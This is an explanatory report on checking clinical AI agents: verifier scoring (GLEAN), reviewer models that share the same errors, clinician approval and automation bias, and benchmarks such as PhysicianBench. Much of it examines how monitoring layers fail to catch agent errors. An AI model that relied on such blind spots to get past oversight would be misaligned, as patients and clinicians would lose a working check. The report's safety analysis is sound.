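Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which halves the weight of a step each time another one follows. They reason that early steps are noisier because the agent has little information. Finally, GLEAN turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right:

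$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wS_T + b)}}$$

The values of $w$ and $b$ come from 100 earlier runs in which the researchers knew whether the diagnosis was correct. GLEAN averages the probability over many plausible values of $w$ and $b$. With several guidelines, it uses both the lowest and the average rating for each step.

This constructed example is loosely based on a case in the paper. An agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. For simplicity, $w$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

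| Step | Rating | Log-odds | Total so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history fits | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| The examination finds no fever or tenderness | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.15 | 46% |
| Blood tests suggest inflammation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 68% |
| A CT scan supports the diagnosis | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.58 | 93% |

Each total is half the previous total plus the new log-odds. If the earlier runs had shown that such ratings were too optimistic, the fitted values might be $w = 0.6$ and $b = -0.5$, and the same total would give 74% instead of 93%.

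The example also shows that an agent can ignore an early warning sign and still get a high probability if its last step looks good, because the examination lowers the total by only 0.21 by the end.

If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN retrieves one more guideline for the diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses. It then lowers the rating of any step that fits a competing diagnosis well.

#### Discrimination and calibration

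A good verifier should score correct diagnoses above wrong ones (discrimination), and its probabilities should match how often the diagnoses are right (calibration). Zhang and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of correct diagnoses.

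GLEAN was tested on three abdominal diseases, using patients from MIMIC-IV. This table compares the version of GLEAN with extra checks to self-consistency, which runs the agent 16 times and counts how often the answers agree. Both used Qwen3-30B, an open model.

| Disease | AUROC, self-consistency / GLEAN | Calibration error, self-consistency / GLEAN | Wrong diagnoses in the most confident half, self-consistency / GLEAN |
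|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.913 / 0.986 | 0.189 / 0.103 | 16.7% / 3.7% |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 0.849 / 0.958 | 0.102 / 0.070 | 14.4% / 4.8% |
| Pancreatitis (inflamed pancreas) | 0.823 / 0.906 | 0.209 / 0.075 | 37.3% / 28.3% |

GLEAN did better on every measure, but its probabilities were still off by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Among the half of pancreatitis diagnoses to which it gave the highest probabilities, more than a quarter were wrong. That share also depends on how often the agent misdiagnosed the disease, but a hospital still could not safely skip human review for those patients.

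With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and a single guideline, AUROC rose from 0.632 when the guideline was blank to 0.757 with a short abstract and 0.857 with the full text. Fitting $w$ and $b$ hardly changed AUROC but reduced the calibration error from 0.223 to 0.036.

Half the diagnoses in the test were wrong by design. If an agent is right more or less than half the time, a hospital would probably have to refit $w$ and $b$ on its own cases. The method also needs a guideline that covers the patient, which is harder to find for someone with several diseases. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 of the agent's runs rated GLEAN 4.67 out of 5 for overall usefulness, but the study did not test whether GLEAN helped them catch more errors. Like TAO, GLEAN has not been shown to stop a harmful order.

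### Reviewers that miss the same errors

The main objection to both designs is that models built in similar ways may miss the same errors. In the main TAO comparisons, every reviewer ran on the same model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers may make correlated errors. In the main GLEAN tests, the same model made the diagnosis and checked it.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of an agent's wrong orders. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the wrong orders get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same orders, 20% get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If the reviewers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

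$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two reviewers that each miss 20%, this is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$. A correlation of 0.25 gives 8%, twice the rate for independent reviewers.

Correlations of about this size or larger are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which would let about 10% of wrong orders past the two reviewers in the example. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ models is worth as

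$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. For the nine models this is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Those questions weren't medical, but shared errors also occur on medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from one small model for each question in a medical exam set. All eight agreed from the start on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe to act on.

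Systems from different companies can also fail on the same cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven commercial systems 32 real cases, most with X-rays or other images. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority picked the same wrong option. The researchers chose cases they expected models to get wrong, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. Because the systems failed about four times in five, any two would have agreed on pass or fail 66.8% of the time if their errors had been independent. They actually agreed 74.4% of the time, which is modestly higher.

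Using better models may not stop a reviewer from sharing the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong. They also make fewer errors in total, so a pair of them may miss fewer errors even if their errors are more correlated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model or tools may fail together, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

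### Different models, outside evidence and rules

One option is to use reviewers from different model families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports this, since it found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The genuine shared errors came from a common convention or shortcut. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. A panel of reviewer models could similarly share an outdated dosing convention.

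Choosing two reviewers from different model families may help only slightly, however. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a hospital would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who built the models.

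A different model also has to be a good reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in software code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But combining the two models was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability. A weaker outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

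Evidence from outside the models seems more promising. Wang and colleagues had their model search for documents that argued against its unanimous exam answers, then answer again. It changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3–5.5% of its correct ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. The effect of the full guideline text in GLEAN also suggests that outside evidence is more promising, as does the Charité test, in which a larger checker that read the same documents did not clearly reduce severe errors.

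The information each component reads can matter more than the number of components. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) examines systems that interpret photographs of skin with a search tool and a reasoning model. The tool and the model agreed on a wrong answer in 71% of faulty cases when the tool searched from a cropped part of the image, but they mostly failed separately when it searched from the full image. If a second model reviews a potassium order by reading only the first model's summary, it will miss any kidney result the summary leaves out, so it needs to query the record itself.

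Fixed rules are a third way to reduce errors that a model and its reviewer have in common. Code that blocks potassium when the latest blood potassium level is high doesn't share a language model's misconceptions about dosing, but both can still fail if the recorded level is wrong.

A hospital can measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap before relying on any mix of them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that each site do this for clinicians and a model, using its own cases, and the same test would work for two models. The test should include correct orders as well as wrong ones. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found that models often located the relevant passage in a clinical note but gave the same verdict on the wrong note and its corrected version. If the test had only wrong orders, a reviewer that flags both versions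 would appear to catch every error. Adding a second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If either reviewer can block an order, and each wrongly blocks 10% of correct orders, together they block 19% of correct orders when their false alarms are independent.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* also cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which models' errors were more similar to one another than to physicians' errors. This is a good reason to have a clinician as the last reviewer, though clinicians miss errors too.

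## Approval of the final action by a clinician

A clinician's review is usually the last check before an action takes effect. The agent drafts an order, message or care plan and places it in a queue, where a clinician edits, approves or rejects it. Nothing reaches the nurse or the patient before then. Ye and colleagues point out that when systems only give advice, clinicians have to turn the text into orders by hand, which adds work and risks transcription errors. Having the agent prepare the order largely avoids both problems.

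### What makes an approval real

Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval at level A2. To give it, a doctor signing the potassium order would need to see the latest blood result and its time, the kidney function, the current drugs and the proposed dose. The doctor would also need access to the record entry behind each of these, and time to read it. Rejecting the order should be about as easy as signing it. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, or one click signs the whole queue, the approval is nominal, because the signature is not evidence that anyone checked the order against the patient's record.

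European law sets a similar standard for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing such a system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and be able to override or interrupt it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A tool isn't high-risk merely because it writes clinical text, so the rule doesn't cover some drafting systems.

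### Whether clinicians notice wrong output

The experiment closest to a real approval queue had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes this 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of them with errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterward, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

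Physicians trained in AI are still susceptible to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using language models. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

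The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the harm was confined to the three cases with errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not test whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

Showing clinicians the sources for an AI system's answer does not always keep them from abandoning a correct answer of their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong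 answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). The physician kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where at least one source seemed to support it.

Trusting the sources was sensible on average, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought the sources supported its answer and 66% of the others. But it misled physicians when a wrong answer looked well supported, and many severe errors got past the gate at the Charité in the same way. However, these subgroups are small, and physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have rated its sources more favorably. Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour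 and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

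*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect. Experts judged whether a pathology measurement was above or below a 25% threshold, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they changed a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not the share of AI errors that experts missed. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

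Evidence from real care is also mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs, including anticoagulants. A randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison did not test how physicians responded to wrong output, and the notes would look just as similar if they had mostly ignored the chatbot.

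### Why edit rates say little about safety

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real pilots, clinicians used relatively few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

Clinicians may change only a draft's tone or length, so a high edit rate doesn't mean that they are catching errors. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). But 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so some of them must have edited the draft and left the error in it.

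Editing also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Timothy Burdick, one of the study's researchers, says in *Writing patient messages with AI* (Today's Hospitalist) that editing 75% of a draft may take a physician longer than writing the message from scratch. A busy clinician has a reason to sign a poor draft if rejecting it means starting again.

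### Google's g-AMIE study

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a workflow built around physician review. Its system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), interviews a patient by text chat but withholds any diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. A separate agent screens each reply for such advice and can revise the reply up to three times. After the chat, another agent writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and next steps.

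A physician then sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Because this happens after the chat, nobody has to watch the conversation live.

In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold individual advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing which of the three had taken the history. Independent physicians then graded the results, except for the leading diagnosis, which a language model graded.

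| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

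Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. The time saving is less certain because the two figures come from different studies, and physicians who mostly see patients in person may be slow at text consultations.

Physician review did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. The physicians' edits improved its diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Good drafts leave less room for improvement, and the reviewers and graders may have disagreed about what a good note contains. The reviewers also had no specific training for the task. But they consistently corrected invented details, and their edits improved the follow-up recommendations. Because the researchers did not plant errors, the study can't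 show what share of dangerous drafts a reviewer would stop.

The table also does not rank AI and clinicians fairly. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, designed the workflow for an AI system. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, but this workflow required them not to.

Google has since tried AMIE with real patients under closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician watched each of 100 chats live because this version told patients about possible diagnoses. The physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. They made remarks to three patients, in one case to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

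The clinicians who then saw these patients received the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read either. The live supervisor was the safeguard, and the clinicians were not approving anything. A hospital that relied on the clinician's reading instead of a live supervisor would have had no safeguard in about a quarter of those visits. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions a larger test, an ongoing nationwide randomized study with the healthcare provider Included Health.

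### How many errors are left after review

In the Charité test, agents made a severe error in 13.2% of episodes even with both automated safeguards. If a hospital's drafts had the same rate, 132 of every 1,000 would contain a serious error. With $N$ drafts, an error rate $p$ and a reviewer who catches a share $c$ of the errors, the number left is

$$E = N\,p\,(1-c)$$

| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Errors left out of 132 |
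|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumption | 40 |
| 65% | Dermatology physicians who had first answered correctly | 47 |
| 40% | Assumption | 79 |
| 33% | Physicians reviewing drafted messages | 88 |

The two observed rates come from small simulations with other tasks, so they only show that the assumptions are plausible. The dermatology figure is probably too high for an approval queue, because those physicians had settled on their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a doctor who opens a prepared order usually hasn't formed one.

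More drafts contain more errors, and each draft gets less attention unless the hospital adds reviewers. Reading 1,000 drafts takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, but about 8 hours at 30 seconds each. Suppose a hospital goes from 1,000 to 2,000 drafts with the same staff, and the share of errors caught falls from 70% to 40%. The number of missed errors then almost quadruples, from 40 to 158.

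False alarms make this worse. Only about a third of the blocks at the Charité were justified, and clinicians who saw warnings of that quality next to every draft might start dismissing all of them. Ye and colleagues list alert fatigue and over-reliance among the unsolved problems of supervised agents. Clinicians can also add errors to correct drafts. If a reviewer catches 70% of the errors but introduces a serious error into 2% of the 868 correct drafts, 57 drafts are wrong after review instead of 40.

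Many of the severe errors at the Charité were omissions. A clinician who approves each item in the queue won't see a request that the agent never made, so approval could catch almost no omissions of this kind, however carefully the clinician reads.

### Necessary safeguard or formality

Supporters of human approval argue that models still make dangerous mistakes, and that a clinician can notice things that aren't in the record. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that 5% of AI-written discharge instructions were unsafe and concluded that review is essential. Burdick expects physician oversight to remain necessary no matter how good the models become. Even weak review helps, since a clinician who catches only 40% of the 132 errors still stops 53.

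Critics reply that a signature can give false reassurance. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI that writes up consultations, calls clinician oversight a fragile safeguard. It argues that formal responsibility is different from effective control. Clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully write, while also checking it for omissions that are hard to see. *AI Consilium* adds that in randomized trials, physicians working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone. If that also holds for approving orders, a physician's signature may be a weaker safeguard than hospitals assume.

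Routine approval can also blur who is responsible. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a physician may be liable as the final decision-maker, while the hospital may share liability for poor training or oversight, and the developer for a flawed system. Requiring a clinician's signature could shift blame to the person with the least time to prevent the error and weaken the hospital's and the vendor's incentive to fix the agent.

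Reviewers in the experiments caught some errors, so removing review from potassium orders would be hard to justify on present evidence. But they missed enough that a hospital shouldn't treat approval as proof that an order is safe. Danielle Bitterman, quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, similarly calls a human in the loop "an essential safety step" but says "it isn't a single solution". A hospital could measure how many errors its own reviewers miss by adding known errors to a practice queue, as Biro and colleagues did.

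A system could also require clinician approval for fewer actions. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, think it is too vague to require a human in the loop for everything. They would let software flag a missed appointment by itself, have a clinician confirm a suggested kidney test, and keep drug changes under closer human control. The level of oversight would also depend on the patient, because even booking a follow-up visit becomes riskier if kidney function is getting worse. Their framework is conceptual and they have not tested it, but it would leave clinicians more time for the orders that can do the most harm.

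### Directing review to what software cannot verify

A doctor who rechecks the patient's number and the maximum dose is repeating work that code does more reliably. The doctor's time is better spent on statements that code can't settle. In the same framework, Zhu and colleagues want the output to separate what is known, what is missing, what the system has inferred and what needs a physician's judgment. An approval screen for the potassium order might divide the work like this:

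| Statement in the draft | What software can confirm | What the doctor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 2.9 mmol/L this morning. | The value, time and patient match the record. | Does the result fit the patient's condition? |
| Kidney function permits this dose. | A recent result is within the protocol's limit. | Is the patient getting worse since that test? |
| The family doctor has stopped the diuretic. | A letter in the record contains this statement. | Is the letter right, and what is the patient actually taking? |
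| Nothing else needs doing. | The agent has completed every step on a fixed list. | Does this patient need something that isn't on the list? |

A randomized trial supports the general idea of telling clinicians where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the gain. The ratings also applied to each recommendation as a whole and did not identify the doubtful statement.

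How much such flags help depends on how accurately they identify wrong drafts. Suppose software flags 80% of the 132 wrong drafts and 10% of the 868 correct ones, or about 192 in total. If a clinician catches 90% of the errors in flagged drafts and 20% of those in the rest, 32 errors are left. That is fewer than the 40 left by a reviewer who catches 70% of errors across the whole queue, and the clinician reads fewer than a fifth of the drafts closely. But if the software flags only 40% of the wrong drafts, 69 errors are left.

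The lower figure may be more realistic, because errors that reach the clinician have already passed the automated checks. Flags would therefore have to mark not only drafts that a model classifies as suspicious, but also types of statement that software is known to handle badly, such as claims that rest on an outside letter. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of unflagged drafts in full, because the hospital couldn't otherwise tell how many errors the flags miss.

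## Benchmarks that run agents in simulated health records

A hospital depends less on gates and busy reviewers to catch wrong drafts if its agent produces fewer of them. Researchers can count wrong drafts without risk to patients by running the agent in a sandbox and checking what it did. In the test most like a physician's work at the computer, the best agent with a published score completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt. How worrying that is depends on what counted as a failure and how much newer models have improved.

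### One run, from instruction to grade

The low potassium case is a task in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025). The agent must check a patient's latest potassium and order potassium replacement if the level is below a threshold. The prompt also gives the date, the codes for the blood test and the drug, and a dosing rule of 10 mmol by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L below the threshold. If the threshold is 3.5 mmol/L and the patient's potassium is 2.9, the correct order is 60 mmol.

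*PhysicianBench*, a later benchmark from some of the same Stanford researchers, runs each task as follows:

1. Software starts a fresh test server that holds one patient's record and answers the same FHIR requests as a hospital's EHR.
2. The agent receives an instruction with its role, the date, the patient's number, the steps required and the documents to produce.
3. The agent reads and writes through 14 tools until it gives a final response or reaches 100 turns.
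4. A set of graders inspects the new orders on the server and the documents that the agent wrote.
5. Software deletes the server, so the next run starts from an unchanged record.

Without the last step, an order left over from one run could count as a success in the next. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem differently because their server took about 90 seconds to start. Their software checked that each write request was readable and returned a success message to the agent, but never carried out the request. The grader then examined the request itself. The agent therefore could not look up its order afterward to confirm that it had gone through.

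These simulations don't model the passage of time. The patient's potassium doesn't rise after the order, and no new results arrive while the agent is working. The tests therefore measure an agent's ability to prepare an order for signature (A2 on Liu and Liu's scale) much more than its ability to manage a patient over several days (A4).

### Grading by code, by a model or by both

In FHIR-AgentBench, the agent only has to answer a question about the record. A benchmark that includes orders and notes needs several kinds of grader, and *PhysicianBench* uses three.

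| Grader | How it decides | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It looks for a new order on the server and compares the drug, dose and frequency with the accepted values. | It rejects a sound order that the designers did not foresee, such as two doses of 30 mmol instead of one of 60. |
| Mixed | Code calculates the correct value from the record, a language model finds the agent's value in its note, and code compares the two. | It repeats any gap in the data that the code reads. |
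| LLM judge | A language model scores the agent's reasoning or note against a rubric as pass, partial or fail. | It accepts a fluent note with a wrong conclusion, or rejects a correct one with unusual wording. |

Code is the best way to grade orders because it gives the same grade every time. But a check that the expected order exists does not detect a second, harmful order unless the designers also wrote a check for one.

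The mixed grader can penalize a careful agent. In one *PhysicianBench* example, code calculates a stroke-risk score from the patient's age, sex and coded diagnoses. If the patient were the 68-year-old woman whose hypertension appears only in an old clinic note, a grader that relied on the coded diagnoses would mark an agent correct only if it missed the note. Physicians who review the task beforehand may notice the discrepancy, but only if they read the notes as carefully as the agent did.

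Assessing the quality of a plan or an explanation often means either using an LLM judge or paying clinicians to grade every run. A benchmark that uses an LLM judge can at least measure how often the judge agrees with people, as one described below did.

### Early scores on short tasks

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks of ten kinds, written by two physicians. It includes the records of 100 Stanford patients, which contain about 785,000 entries. Half the tasks require only reading the record, and the other half require writing to it. The agent may take at most eight turns.

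The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.7% of the tasks. It completed 85.3% of those that only required reading and 54.0% of those that required a write. Most models also did better on reads than on writes, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on writes (71.3%) than on reads (52.7%).

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they partly measured formatting. The grader accepted only a bare number, so an agent failed if it reported the right blood sugar result in a full sentence. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped them in a code block. Kameron Black, one of the physicians who wrote the tasks, said in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) that newer models had improved a surprising amount, especially once the team accounted for such error patterns.

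The tasks also require less clinical judgment than they appear to. An agent can order 60 mmol of potassium by following a dosing rule in its prompt, without assessing whether that rule is appropriate for a patient with failing kidneys.

### Longer tasks from real consultations

The tasks in *PhysicianBench* come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's chart and replies with advice. The researchers started with 185 cases and ended with 100 tasks in 21 specialties. To protect patients' privacy, they shifted dates and test values, removed some diagnoses, added irrelevant ones and had a language model rewrite the notes.

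Eleven physicians then reviewed the tasks for clarity, medical accuracy, safety and consistency with the record. An LLM agent turned their comments into edits, and physicians approved or rejected each edit. Tasks went through at least two rounds on average. The finished tasks take about 27 tool calls each and have 670 checkpoints in total. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

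One task concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the body makes too little cortisol. She reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure despite taking a replacement hormone. The agent has to find the cause of her condition, assess and adjust her dose, refer her to a cardiologist, plan what to do if she doesn't improve, and write all of this up. The task has six checkpoints. Code grades the referral, a mixed grader checks the data, and an LLM judge grades the other four.

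Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls on this task and passed two of the six checkpoints, according to the *PhysicianBench* website. It opened a note stating that the adrenal insufficiency was secondary, meaning the cause lay outside the adrenal glands, but concluded from a high hormone level that the glands themselves had failed. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which isn't appropriate for secondary adrenal insufficiency and can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

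The researchers tested 12 models, running each task three times. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Success in a single run (pass@1) | Success in all three runs (pass^3) | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
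| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |

The weakest model, Grok-4.20, completed 5.3% of the tasks. The reported margin of 1.2 points for GPT-5.5 covers only the variation between runs. Because the benchmark has only 100 tasks, a different set of similar cases could plausibly move its score by about 8 points in either direction. Scores for single specialties are much less certain because each specialty has only 6 to 18 tasks.

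In a direct comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached wrong conclusions at similar rates, so GPT-5.5's better performance apparently did not come from greater medical knowledge. GPT-5.5 searched the record more on the tasks where it did better, and it copied values from the chart more accurately and covered more of the required items. Claude Opus 4.6's answers sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by stating that a patient wasn't taking a type of stomach drug that was on the medication list.

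### What the agents got wrong

On average across the 12 models, 50.4% of failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 18.8% tested actions such as orders, 18.4% tested documentation and 12.4% tested data retrieval. *PhysicianBench* concludes that reasoning is the main bottleneck. This may be right, but the figures are shares of all failures rather than failure rates, so they depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, so even an agent that failed checkpoints at random would have about half its failures in reasoning.

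Most reasoning failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were incomplete answers or near misses, in which the agent was on the right track but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Completely wrong conclusions, like the one in the adrenal case, were rare. Their documentation failures mostly followed from earlier mistakes, and their retrieval failures mostly happened because the agent never ran the necessary search.

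Action failures had a different main cause, as the agent often wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it. This can be worse than forgetting the order, because a doctor who reads in the note that the patient has a referral has no reason to make one. As with the omissions at the Charité, a gate that checks proposed orders can't catch this failure, because no order was proposed. But a hospital could have software compare the orders named in the note with those in the record before accepting a task as complete.

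Better models alone may not solve this problem. Action failures made up 14% to 21% of failures in both strong and weak models, though stronger models had fewer failures overall.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single run can't distinguish a dependable agent from a lucky one, so benchmarks increasingly repeat each task. Suppose an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. Three measures summarize the result:

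- **pass@1** is the chance that one run succeeds, which is $c/n$.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed.

The standard estimates count the possible ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Chen and colleagues introduced the first formula in 2021 for models that write code. The second comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

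For example, suppose an agent attempts the potassium task five times and succeeds three times, so pass@1 is 60%. The five runs form ten possible pairs. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%.

For an agent that acts, pass^k is usually more relevant than pass@k. Pass@k is useful in programming because programmers can generate several versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. There is no such test for a potassium order on a ward, and the first attempt may already have reached the patient.

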